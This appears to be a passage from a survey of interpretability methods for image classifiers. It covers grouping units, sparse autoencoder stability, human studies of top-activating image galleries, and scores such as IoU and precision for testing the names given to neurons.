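Cao and colleagues object that methods of this kind cannot show which parts of the model are responsible for a concept. The weights measure how much each channel contributes, but many channels may have some weight in every group, so a researcher who wants to mask whole units still has to choose a cutoff.

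### Groups of units without clustering

FALCON (Kalibhat and colleagues, 2023) is closer to NeurFlow because it explains small groups of units as well as single ones. It takes its descriptions from image captions, so it needs text but no hand-labelled concepts. Cao and colleagues note that FALCON does not examine how the groups affect one another or the classifier's output.

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, start from one photograph instead of a set of units. They record only whether each unit is on (above zero) or off, and measure the distance between two photographs by counting the units whose states differ. They take the first photograph and its closest neighbours, usually 5 to 10 images in all, and find the units with the same state in every image. From these units, they choose the 9 to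 15 whose shared states are rarest among the remaining photographs. All photographs that match the first photograph on every chosen unit form a *Relaxed Decision Region*.

Units that are off can matter as much as units that are on. A unit that is on in all eight neighbours and in 10% of other photographs has a difference of 0.90. One that is off in all eight but on in 95% of other photographs has a difference of 0.95, so the method would choose it first. NeurFlow cannot find the second kind of unit from its top patches.

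The method needs no labels, although Chang and colleagues used some to evaluate it. They trained classifiers only to tell cats from dogs, then checked whether photographs in the same region tended to show the same breed. In ResNet50, 41% of the photographs in a region showed the same breed as the starting photograph, compared with 33% of its nearest neighbours by the same distance measure. The procedure has no random step, so repeating it unchanged gives the same units. The breed test does not show whether starting from a different photograph of the same feature, or using a different collection of neighbours, would give the same units.

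Granular Concept Circuits, a method by Kwon and colleagues, uses masking and shared top images to link units into groups that span several layers. It needs no labels and builds one group for each unit that responds unusually strongly to the photograph under study. This gave 17 groups for a photograph of a scoreboard and 11 for one of a window screen. The requirement that linked units share top images guarantees that the top images within a group are similar, much as clustering does in NeurFlow.

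The size of these groups depends on how strong a link must be to count. Kwon and colleagues tried cut-offs from the 60th to the 95th percentile and found that masking the groups had a broadly similar effect on the logit across that range. This tests the groups' influence but does not show that they kept the same members. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that strict cut-offs can split one concept across several groups.

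### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* replaces groups of units with directions that it learns from data. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j c_j\, \mathbf{w}_j$$

Each vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ is a *feature*, the coefficient $c_j$ is its strength on the current image, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The features are learned without labels. There are usually many more features than units, but only a few coefficients are above zero for any one image.

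In the example with three units, suppose the petal feature is (9, 7, 0) and the wing feature is (0, 7, 9). A photograph with both might produce the activations (9, 14, 9). Masking the petal group sets A and B to zero and leaves (0, 0, 9), which also removes B's response to the wing. Subtracting the petal feature leaves (0, 7, 9), which keeps that response. Subtracting a feature is therefore better than masking a group of whole units, provided the autoencoder has found the right features.

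Two autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) tested this on DINOv2, a large vision model, using four autoencoder training runs that differed only in their random seed. A common type of autoencoder scored about 0.5 for the similarity of its features across runs, where 1 is a perfect match. Classical methods, which include matrix factorisation, were more stable but reproduced the activations less accurately.

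As a remedy, the paper proposed making each feature a weighted average of representative data points, and reported stability close to that of the classical methods. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found this comparison unfair because all the runs with the new method had started from the same features, so they agreed perfectly before training began. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run a different start, on a small language model, the runs ended about 0.35 apart with the new method and 0.17 apart with an ordinary autoencoder.

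Brzozowski and Chung also found that activations in DINOv2, a vision model, have a large average component, which distorts the similarity measurement by making unrelated directions look alike. The representative data points had an average similarity of 0.30 before the researchers subtracted this component and almost exactly zero afterwards.

More recent work has improved stability without a shared start. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best coefficients for each input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder estimates them all in a single step. Across two vision models and two language models, its features were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six existing types of autoencoder, and its coefficients were 35.9% more consistent.

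They also tested the methods on artificial activations made from known features. One popular autoencoder recovered about 3,000 features almost perfectly but failed when there were about 12,000, while the new method succeeded in all 16 settings. Agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true features. This supports using agreement between runs as a sign that features are real, at least when the activations resemble the artificial ones.

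Checking whether features recur across training runs can reveal problems that a convincing description hides. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Many features recurred across runs on the trained model, but few did on the random one. According to the paper, a feature can have a plausible explanation even if it never appears in another run.

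No one has run a comparable test on NeurFlow's groups; Cao and colleagues tested only the stability of its core concept neurons. The clustering has no random start, so it always returns the same groups for the same patches, but this agreement is automatic, like that of autoencoders that share a starting point. A researcher could split the photographs of a class in half, run NeurFlow on each half, and count how often two units grouped together in one half are also grouped together in the other. Repeating this on a classifier with random weights would show how much agreement to expect without any learning.

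## Showing the images that activate a group most

Once the units are grouped, a researcher has to show what each group responds to, usually with a small gallery of example images and a caption. How convincing the gallery looks depends partly on what the researcher chooses to display.

### What goes into the gallery

A gallery has room for only a few images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) showed raters 15 for each unit. A NeurFlow group can contain hundreds of patches, so the researcher has to choose which to print. If a group has 45 patches of petals and 5 of wings, a random draw of nine patches will include no wings 35% of the time, and a random draw of 20 will include none 7% of the time. Printing the nine strongest patches instead will always leave out the wings if they rank just below those nine.

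Cao and colleagues cropped the photographs before running them through the classifier, so nothing outside a patch could have caused its activation. But readers lose the context, and a small pink square could come from a petal or an umbrella. Bau and colleagues showed whole images and highlighted the regions where the unit was most active. Dravid and colleagues gave their language model heatmaps for the same purpose. Highlighting keeps the context, but the activation of a unit in a late layer depends on a large part of the photograph, so the feature that activates it may lie partly outside the highlighted region.

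For a convolutional unit, the ranking also depends on whether the researcher uses the average activation across the image or the maximum. Suppose one photograph gives an activation of 1 at all 49 positions of a 7 by 7 grid, and another gives 20 at one position and 0 elsewhere. The first ranks higher by average (1 against 0.41), and the second ranks higher by maximum (20 against 1). Ranking by the average therefore favours features that fill the photograph, such as a meadow of flowers, over small ones, such as a single bloom.

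Some galleries also include the images that activate a unit least, which can help narrow down the feature. If white daisies are among these images for a "petal" unit, for example, colour probably matters. But many layers turn negative values into zero, so a large share of the images may tie for the lowest value. To make the weakest images informative, researchers need to rank them by their values before that step.

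None of these choices protects against deliberate deception, because someone can alter a model so that its exemplary images mislead.

### Who writes the caption

Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, write the captions. They asked it for a list of common features and a caption of one or two sentences. The caption had to describe only what was visible, without guesses about the story behind the images or opinions such as "beautiful". This approach needs no fixed list of concepts and no human effort. Cao and colleagues judged that GPT-4o correctly identified the common features in their example, the class "great white shark".

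However, the instructions assume that the images are alike. They describe the images as "similar", ask what they have in common and allow the model to ignore outliers, but don't let it answer that the images share nothing. Cao and colleagues included that option in a separate prompt, which asked how the features in one layer combine to form those in the next. A fluent caption is therefore weak evidence that a group's images are alike. A researcher could check this by giving the model random patches from the same photographs. If it reports a "common feature" for those too, its captions for the real groups are little evidence that their images are alike.

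Dravid and colleagues asked the more open question of whether a neuron responded to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. They repeated the test on five separate samples of 100 neurons, which shows how much the result depends on the neurons chosen.

People do not always agree on captions either. Bau and colleagues took descriptions people had written for AlexNet's units and asked new raters whether each one fitted most of the highlighted regions. The raters accepted the description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, but for only 57 of the 96 in the first. Another group of raters agreed with 91% of the accepted descriptions in the last layer and 82% in the first. People seem to agree more easily about objects than about textures and edges.

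A caption that fits every image in the gallery may still be wrong about other images. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that ratings of top images measure only part of how well a caption fits, and their paper *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) develops ways to collect ratings on other images too.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

If the images that activate a unit most show what it responds to, people should be able to use them to predict its response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, and learned the right answer after each choice. Random guessing would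 be right half the time.

The study mainly aimed to compare photographs with *synthetic images*, which are made by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units from nine layers. They were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and about half the time with no gallery. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered almost four seconds faster. Many researchers had expected synthetic images to isolate the feature more precisely, since a photograph of a dog's eye usually contains the rest of the dog.

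A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the size and content of the gallery. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, participants scored 73% with photographs and about 65% with synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The 13 non-experts did about as well as the ten experts.

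Papers often print galleries for the units that look clearest, so Borowski and colleagues also compared units picked for clarity with units picked at random. The clear ones did only slightly better. Synthetic images may have improved since then. *VITAL* (2025) reports a study with 58 participants in which a newer method of making them did better than earlier ones.

These results support the likeness claim for most of the units tested, since participants could hardly have used a gallery to judge new photographs if its images had nothing in common. They give much less support to any particular caption, because the two new photographs were so different. One was among the 110 or so, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most, and the other was among the 20 that activated it least. If a gallery shows pink petals and the choice is between a rose and a snowplough, for example, people who think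 the unit responds to petals, to pink or to blurred greenery will all correctly choose the rose.

Participants could even succeed without a clear idea of the feature. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when people chose correctly, and could not explain how they had done it. The easiest units tended to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. The hardest units had varied galleries or responded to features that matched no familiar concept. For one unit in the last layer tested, four of ten participants chose correctly with photographs and nine of ten with synthetic images.

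### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A harder task requires people to know which part of an image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit, made two copies of each, and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy. They placed one square where it lowered the unit's activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

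Five groups of fifty people took part online, each under a different condition, and each person answered 18 main questions. Four groups saw a gallery of nine strongly activating images: photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. The fifth group saw no gallery. Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how well someone would do by following a simple rule and ignoring the gallery.

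| Basis for the choice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| No gallery | 60% |
| Rule: pick the copy where the main object is less hidden | 63% |
| Rule: pick the copy where the square hides less contrast | 63% |
| Photographs, a mixture or blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |

Seeing a gallery therefore added only about 7 percentage points, and all four kinds of gallery helped about equally. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain these results, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The online setting doesn't explain them either, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment online and again found that photographs worked better than synthetic images.

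People's scores varied widely between units. They did well on a unit that apparently responded to yellow and black, but for most units they were close to chance or just above it. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects. The method may have lowered scores, because a square of fixed size cannot cover an irregular feature exactly.

In the bee example, if petals and green blur appear in every image, a gallery can help people recognise similar photographs but not predict the effect of covering the petals, because the images can share several features, including some that the units ignore.

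### Replacing the gallery with uninformative images

Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said they used the weakly activating images to work by elimination. Once they recognised which photograph belonged with those images, they chose the other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people could do with this strategy. They give the example of a unit whose least activating images show corn. A participant can reject the photograph of corn, and so choose correctly, without knowing what the unit responds to.

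Their control used material from a 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, which extended the original task to nine models. Colin and colleagues kept the weak images but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of the ranking, at about position 25,000 out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit, so people who relied on the strong images should have scored 50%. Participants instead scored 60.0% for ResNet50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, over 1,840 trials. Both scores are too far above 50% to plausibly be luck.

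Raw scores from this task therefore overstate what people learn from the strong images, and by different amounts for different models. The 2023 study scored ResNet50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. The strong images added 23 of a possible 40 points for ResNet50 and about 26 of a possible 46 for ViT-B/32, roughly 57% in both cases. It is safer to conclude that these scores do not show either model to be easier to interpret.

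The control weakens the original result less. Colin and colleagues did not test GoogLeNet, but if its baseline were also 60%, a score of 92% would be 80% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score, compared with 84% if the baseline were 50%. Elimination with weak images also cannot explain the 73% scored by participants who saw one strong photograph and no weak ones. People learn something from strongly activating photographs, though less than the raw scores suggest.

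Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants saw nine top-activating images with heatmaps and a synthetic image, then either clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a standard classifier. Features that were active in a small area were easier to understand than diffuse ones.

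Another problem with human captions is that people may be confident in a description that others would not give. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their independent written descriptions of the same feature agreed least for that model.

These experiments all tested single units or autoencoder features, with images from many classes. NeurFlow's galleries come from groups of units and show patches from one class. In the same tasks with bee patches, elimination would probably help less, because the weak images would also be parts of bee photographs. Telling petals from leaves is also harder than telling a rose from a snowplough, so people would probably score lower.

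### Random directions also produce similar images

An older objection accepts that exemplary images look alike but denies that this says anything special about the units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared units with random weighted sums of units. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations on image $x$, the top images for unit $i$ are those with the largest values of $\phi_i(x)$. For a random list of weights $v$, also called a random *direction*, the top images are those with the largest values of

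$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = \sum_i v_i\, \phi_i(x)$$

Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for single units with those for random directions in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, using images the networks had not seen in training. In both networks, the top images for random directions seemed to share features just as those for single units did. For one random direction, the top images appeared to be digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents.

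For example, suppose a layer has two units, and flowers give activations near (9, 1), wings near (1, 9) and leaves near (4, 4). A random direction might be 0.8 times the first unit plus 0.6 times the second. This sum is about 7.8 for flowers, 6.2 for wings and 5.6 for leaves, so its top images are all flowers, even though neither unit computes the sum. Whenever similar photographs produce similar activations, many directions will each have top images that look alike.

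The evidence in the 2013 paper is informal, because Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, knew which came from random directions and gave no scores. Handwritten digits are also an easy case, because there are only ten and any short row of top images is likely to repeat one or two. The AlexNet result is more relevant to photographs, but the evidence for it is only a few printed rows of images.

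Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with numbers. They used Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of all its values, then compared these regions with the pixels labelled for each concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the marked region and the concept}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

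They counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score, the *intersection over union*, was above 0.04. This threshold is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and the concept covers 1,000, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough.

"Network Dissection" applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The rotation replaces the layer's 256 units with 256 new units, each a random weighted sum of the originals. Together the new units carry the same information, so a network that undoes the rotation before the next layer makes the same predictions. But the number of different concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the rotation should have made no difference.

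The two findings can both be true. Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts, so their total would also fall if many rotated units matched the same few. They did not test whether the rotated units' top images looked alike. Their result shows that AlexNet's own units match named concepts better than random directions do. But similar top images are not evidence that a unit does so, because a random direction's top images may also look alike. A gallery of petals can therefore show that a group's top images share a feature, but not that this is unusual.

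Recent theory suggests why individual units might have a special role. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) analysed networks that learn to classify data generated from a set of hidden features. They proved that the best solution gives each feature its own unit if activations cannot be negative, the network must keep them small, and there are exactly as many units as features. In their simulations, networks that allowed negative activations still captured all the features, but mixed them across units. Real classifiers probably have far more features than units, so the theorem gives a reason to expect some units to represent a single feature, but does not guarantee that any given unit does.

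In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored directions by the average similarity of their top five images, as measured by another network. In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small photographs, directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than single units. Some of that advantage may come from the clustering itself, as with NeurFlow's groups.

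Automatic scores of this kind make it practical to compare thousands of galleries, but they only approximate human judgement. Klindt and colleagues' measure predicted people's choices moderately well in ResNet50's early layers and less well in later ones, where NeurFlow found the petal group. A different score, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), matched people's choice of the more uniform of two sets of top images 79% of the time.

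## Testing the name given to a group

A researcher cannot tell from the top images whether a group of units detects petals, because they leave out every photograph with petals on which the group stays inactive and nearly all the photographs without petals. To test the name, the researcher has to compare it with the group's activations on the whole collection and choose a score for how well the two agree, but many common scores miss obvious mistakes.

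### Recall, precision and overlap

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six photographs: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active on the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet". They compare four possible names using three ratios:

- *Recall*: of the images that activate the unit, the share that fit the name.
- *Precision*: of the images that fit the name, the share that activate the unit.
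- *Intersection over union* (IoU): the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do either.

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect precision because every dog and every cat activates it. Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than the other three names.

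These definitions treat the name as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Some papers instead treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps recall and precision.

When human raters judge whether a name fits the top images, they measure recall and nothing else. The invented group that responds to strong pink shows how misleading this can be. It is active on 150 of 1,000 photographs, and its fifty exemplary images all show pink petals. Suppose a researcher labels the whole collection for three possible names:

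| Name | Photographs that fit | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| petals | 200 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| pink petals | 62 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| strong pink | 140 | 135 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

All three names fit all fifty exemplary images, so raters who saw only those would give each name full marks.

### Which scores notice a wrong name

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for the scores themselves. Both start with a name that fits a unit and then corrupt the labels for that name. The *missing-labels test* deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which simulates a name that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* adds positive labels to random images until the number of positive labels has roughly doubled, which simulates a name that is too broad. In both tests, a reliable score should fall by more than 0.001 on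 a scale from 0 to 1.

They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in every test. Only five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, F1, AUPRC, correlation and cosine similarity.

F1 combines precision and recall and always ranks names in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over a range of cut-offs. Correlation measures how closely the activations rise and fall with the labels. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages, so adding a constant to a unit's activations can distort it.

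The table gives the share of real units for which some of the scores fell:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
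| Correlation on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Most failures happen because the concept is rare. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 50,000 images and its name fits exactly those 10. Accuracy, the share of images on which the name and the unit match, is 1. If the researcher doubles the positive labels by adding 10 wrong ones, IoU falls to 0.5, but accuracy falls only to 0.9998 because both are still negative on almost every image.

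AUC has the same weakness. It is the chance that a random active image fits the name better than a random inactive one. Ten wrong labels among almost 50,000 inactive images hardly change it. The experiments in which people choose between two photographs measure something close to AUC. In the simulations, every score except recall passed the extra-labels test for units active on more than 10% of images, so the choice of score matters less for common features.

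Correlation passes when the researcher uses all the images, but fails with 25 top images and 25 random ones. The random images rarely include any of the wrong labels, so the score behaves much like recall. Huang and colleagues illustrated a case of this mistake with "2000" and "2001".

In practice, a wrong name may add related images rather than random ones. "Animal", for example, adds bears and monkeys to the pets. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got almost the same results.

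A score that passes both tests can still be poor, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose correct names they knew, such as the class units in a classifier's last layer. They scored every pairing of unit and name, then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation was highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and IoU and F1 at 0.81. Recall was only 0.67, but precision reached 0.80, almost level with IoU, despite failing the missing-labels test. Class units may differ from the hidden units that researchers usually want to name.

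Recall is popular because it is cheap to measure, since raters need to see only the images that activate the unit. The other scores need labels for the whole collection, and most of those images will not fit the name. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, also titled *Beyond Top Activations*, reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They show raters the most informative images more often, then correct for the uneven selection. An image ten times as likely to appear as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. This cut the cost of rating by a factor of about 30.

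Another approach is to have an image generator draw pictures that fit the name and check whether they activate the unit. This measures precision, but it cannot give a reliable IoU if the researcher assumes that no other image fits the name, because real photographs of petals, for example, would then count as images without petals. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with human ratings, then combining the two as F1.

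### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images

A name that fits only the images that activate a unit most might be good enough if most of the unit's effect on the classifier came from those images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet50. They masked every channel, one at a time, and measured the effect on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. To measure the effect, they averaged the change in accuracy and the change in loss, a penalty that grows as the correct class gets a lower probability. They then added up the sizes of these effects, whether masking helped or hurt, and calculated what share came from the images that activated the channel most.

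| Top images included | All layers | First layer | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

The top 100 images have over seven times as much effect as an average set of 100, but they account for only 1.5% of the total effect. Even in the last stage, where high activations matter most, the top tenth of images accounts for less than half of it.

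This total includes many small changes, most of which probably don't alter the predicted class. It also covers all 1,000 classes, whereas a researcher who asks whether ResNet50 uses petals to recognise bees cares mainly about photographs that might be labelled "bee". The effect on that one logit could be more concentrated. This table also doesn't show the share for a NeurFlow gallery, because the gallery's 50 patches per unit are the top 2% of patches from a single class. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that defining a concept by the top patches is a limitation, and suggest including a wider range of activations in future.

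Images with lower activations can also show something different from a unit's top images. Unit 136 in ResNet50's last stage responds most to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but many of the images with lower activations show dogs and similar animals. Methods that name a unit from its top images alone miss the dogs. Unit 140 responds to birds at every activation level, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

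Oikarinen and Weng describe each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, chosen to fit the whole range of activations. One such sum includes 2.78 for "snowmobile" and 2.60 for "ski". They tested these descriptions by having another model predict each unit's activation on new images from the description alone. For ResNet50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that uses the top 100 images, and 0.12 for Network Dissection.

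They then replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the loss changed. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the unit's average activation and 1 is a perfect substitute, the weighted sums scored 0.07 and the older names scored 0.02 or less. Even the best descriptions therefore left out most of what the units contributed to the classifier's predictions.

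More recently, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, used sparse autoencoders to find patterns in the units' contributions to the output instead of in their activations. They report that this reveals causes that cannot be found from activations alone.

### Units that respond to far more than their name

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, named the 64 units of a layer near the end of a scene classifier. For each unit, they compared the images that reached at least 80% of its maximum activation with those at 20% or below. An automatic reasoning system then searched a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia for one that separated the two sets. To check a name, they downloaded up to 100 pictures of the concept and tested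 the unit on 80% of them. They counted the name as confirmed if at least 80% of these test pictures activated the unit.

Of the 32 units whose names were confirmed, 18 were also active on more than half of the pictures retrieved for other names. The worst case was the "fence" unit, which was active on 98.75% of the fence pictures and 77.85% of the others. The "crosswalk" unit was more selective, active on 81.25% of the crosswalk pictures and 23.42% of the others.

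At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 photographs show a fence, the "fence" unit will be active on about 49 of them and on about 740 of the other 950. Its recall is almost perfect, but its precision is 0.06, because only 6% of the photographs that activate it show a fence.

A statistical test did not expose the problem. Sen Sarma and colleagues checked on new pictures whether each unit's activations were higher for its own concept than for others, and 29 of the 32 units passed. The "fence" unit passed with a median activation of 3.07 on fences and 1.61 on everything else. A unit can pass this test even if the two sets of activations overlap heavily.

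A higher activation cut-off reduces false alarms. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), the unit named "central reservation" showed some activation on 85% of pictures without one. It exceeded 40% of its maximum activation on 20% of them, and 60% on 3%. But a higher cut-off also misses more of the pictures that show the concept, so researchers need to report the false-alarm and miss rates at the same cut-off.

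The rates also depend on the collection of pictures. Dalal and colleagues measured them on pictures from Google, then checked them on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. They concluded that the error rates on ADE20K were generally similar to or lower than those on the Google pictures. At a cut-off of 20% of the maximum, the false-alarm rate for "building" fell from 12.3% on the Google pictures to 5.2% on ADE20K, but the rate for "crosswalk" rose from 6.8% to 16.4%. A false-alarm rate from one collection is therefore not a safe upper limit for another.

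Naming units from extreme activations remains common. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses images that activate a unit at 80% or more of its maximum as positive examples, and those that activate it at 20% or less as negative ones. It discards images in between and images that don't activate the unit. But it sets aside 30% of the images to validate the names, which matters because a name can by chance fit the images that suggested it.

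### Units that respond to an absence

A name can also fail because the unit responds partly to the absence of a concept, like the units Hesse and colleagues studied. Such a unit needs only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive input from something else.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. Every image also contains pixels of other colours, and their number does not depend on the class. After training, the output for "no green pixel" has a positive weight on a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight on one that responds to green. The patches that activate this output most therefore show red and blue pixels. Someone who saw only those patches would name the output "red or blue", although red and blue pixels occur in both classes and the output separates the classes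 by green alone.

Some channels in classifiers trained on ImageNet respond to features of one class and are suppressed by features of a similar one. For example, one channel responds to features of the Border Collie and is suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another dog breed. The top images would suggest a name based on the Border Collie alone. That name would be too broad, because it would also fit images in which Leonberger features suppress the channel.

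Adding "not" to a name may not fix this. An earlier naming method produces descriptions such as "X and not Y" by checking which labelled regions overlap with a unit's active regions. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the "not" concept, activations in ResNet50 fell no more than when they pasted in random patches. The unit may be inactive where Y occurs without Y suppressing it.

They recommend showing the patches that activate a unit least alongside those that activate it most, ranked by their activations before the layer sets negative values to zero. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums use the values after that step, so they cover the full range of positive activations but don't measure suppression.

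### How certain a name is

The best-scoring name in one collection of images might not be the best in another. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives margins of error for several scores. For IoU, let $m$ be the number of images that activate the unit, fit the name or do both. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the measured IoU is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

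of its true value. Images that do neither don't count towards $m$, so a huge collection gives little certainty about a rare concept.

In the example, $m$ is 155 for the name "strong pink", and its IoU is 0.87, give or take 0.11, with 95% confidence. If the researcher chose the name from 1,000 candidates, one of them could have scored well by luck. For the margins to hold for all 1,000 at once, the researcher has to divide $\delta$ by 1,000, which widens the margin for "strong pink" to 0.18. The margin for "pink petals", which scored 0.39, is then 0.19. The lowest plausible value for "strong pink" is 0.69 and the highest for "pink petals" is 0.58, so the researcher can still prefer "strong pink".

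A second method, the *bootstrap*, works with any naming procedure. The researcher draws images at random from the original collection, with replacement, to make a new collection of the same size, so some images appear several times and others not at all. The researcher repeats this 100 times, names the unit each time, and counts how often each name comes up.

The paper turns these counts into a *concept prediction set*, a short list of names that probably includes the best one. It adds names, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least a chosen number of runs, such as 95 of 100. If "petals" comes first in 62 runs, "flower" in 25, "pink" in 9 and "leaf" in 4, the first two names account for only 87 runs, so the set also includes "pink", which brings the total to 96.

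The paper applied the bootstrap to two naming methods and three classifiers. The table shows how often the most frequent name won, and how many names it took on average to cover 90% of runs:

| Classifier | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79%, 2.1 names | 67%, 3.1 names |
| ViT-B/16 | 91%, 1.3 names | 51%, 5.9 names |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28%, 7.0 names | 54%, 5.6 names |

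A single name for a unit in ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional classifier, may mostly reflect which images happened to be used. Checking this takes little extra computing time, since the classifier has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs added about 30%.

The paper also proves a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the best name. If the set accounts for 95 of 100 runs, any name outside it came first in at most five. The best name is therefore unlikely to be outside the set, provided that each run usually finds it. The proof assumes that the best name is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other name's by a fixed margin. Researchers rarely know this margin, so they usually cannot calculate the limit for a real unit.

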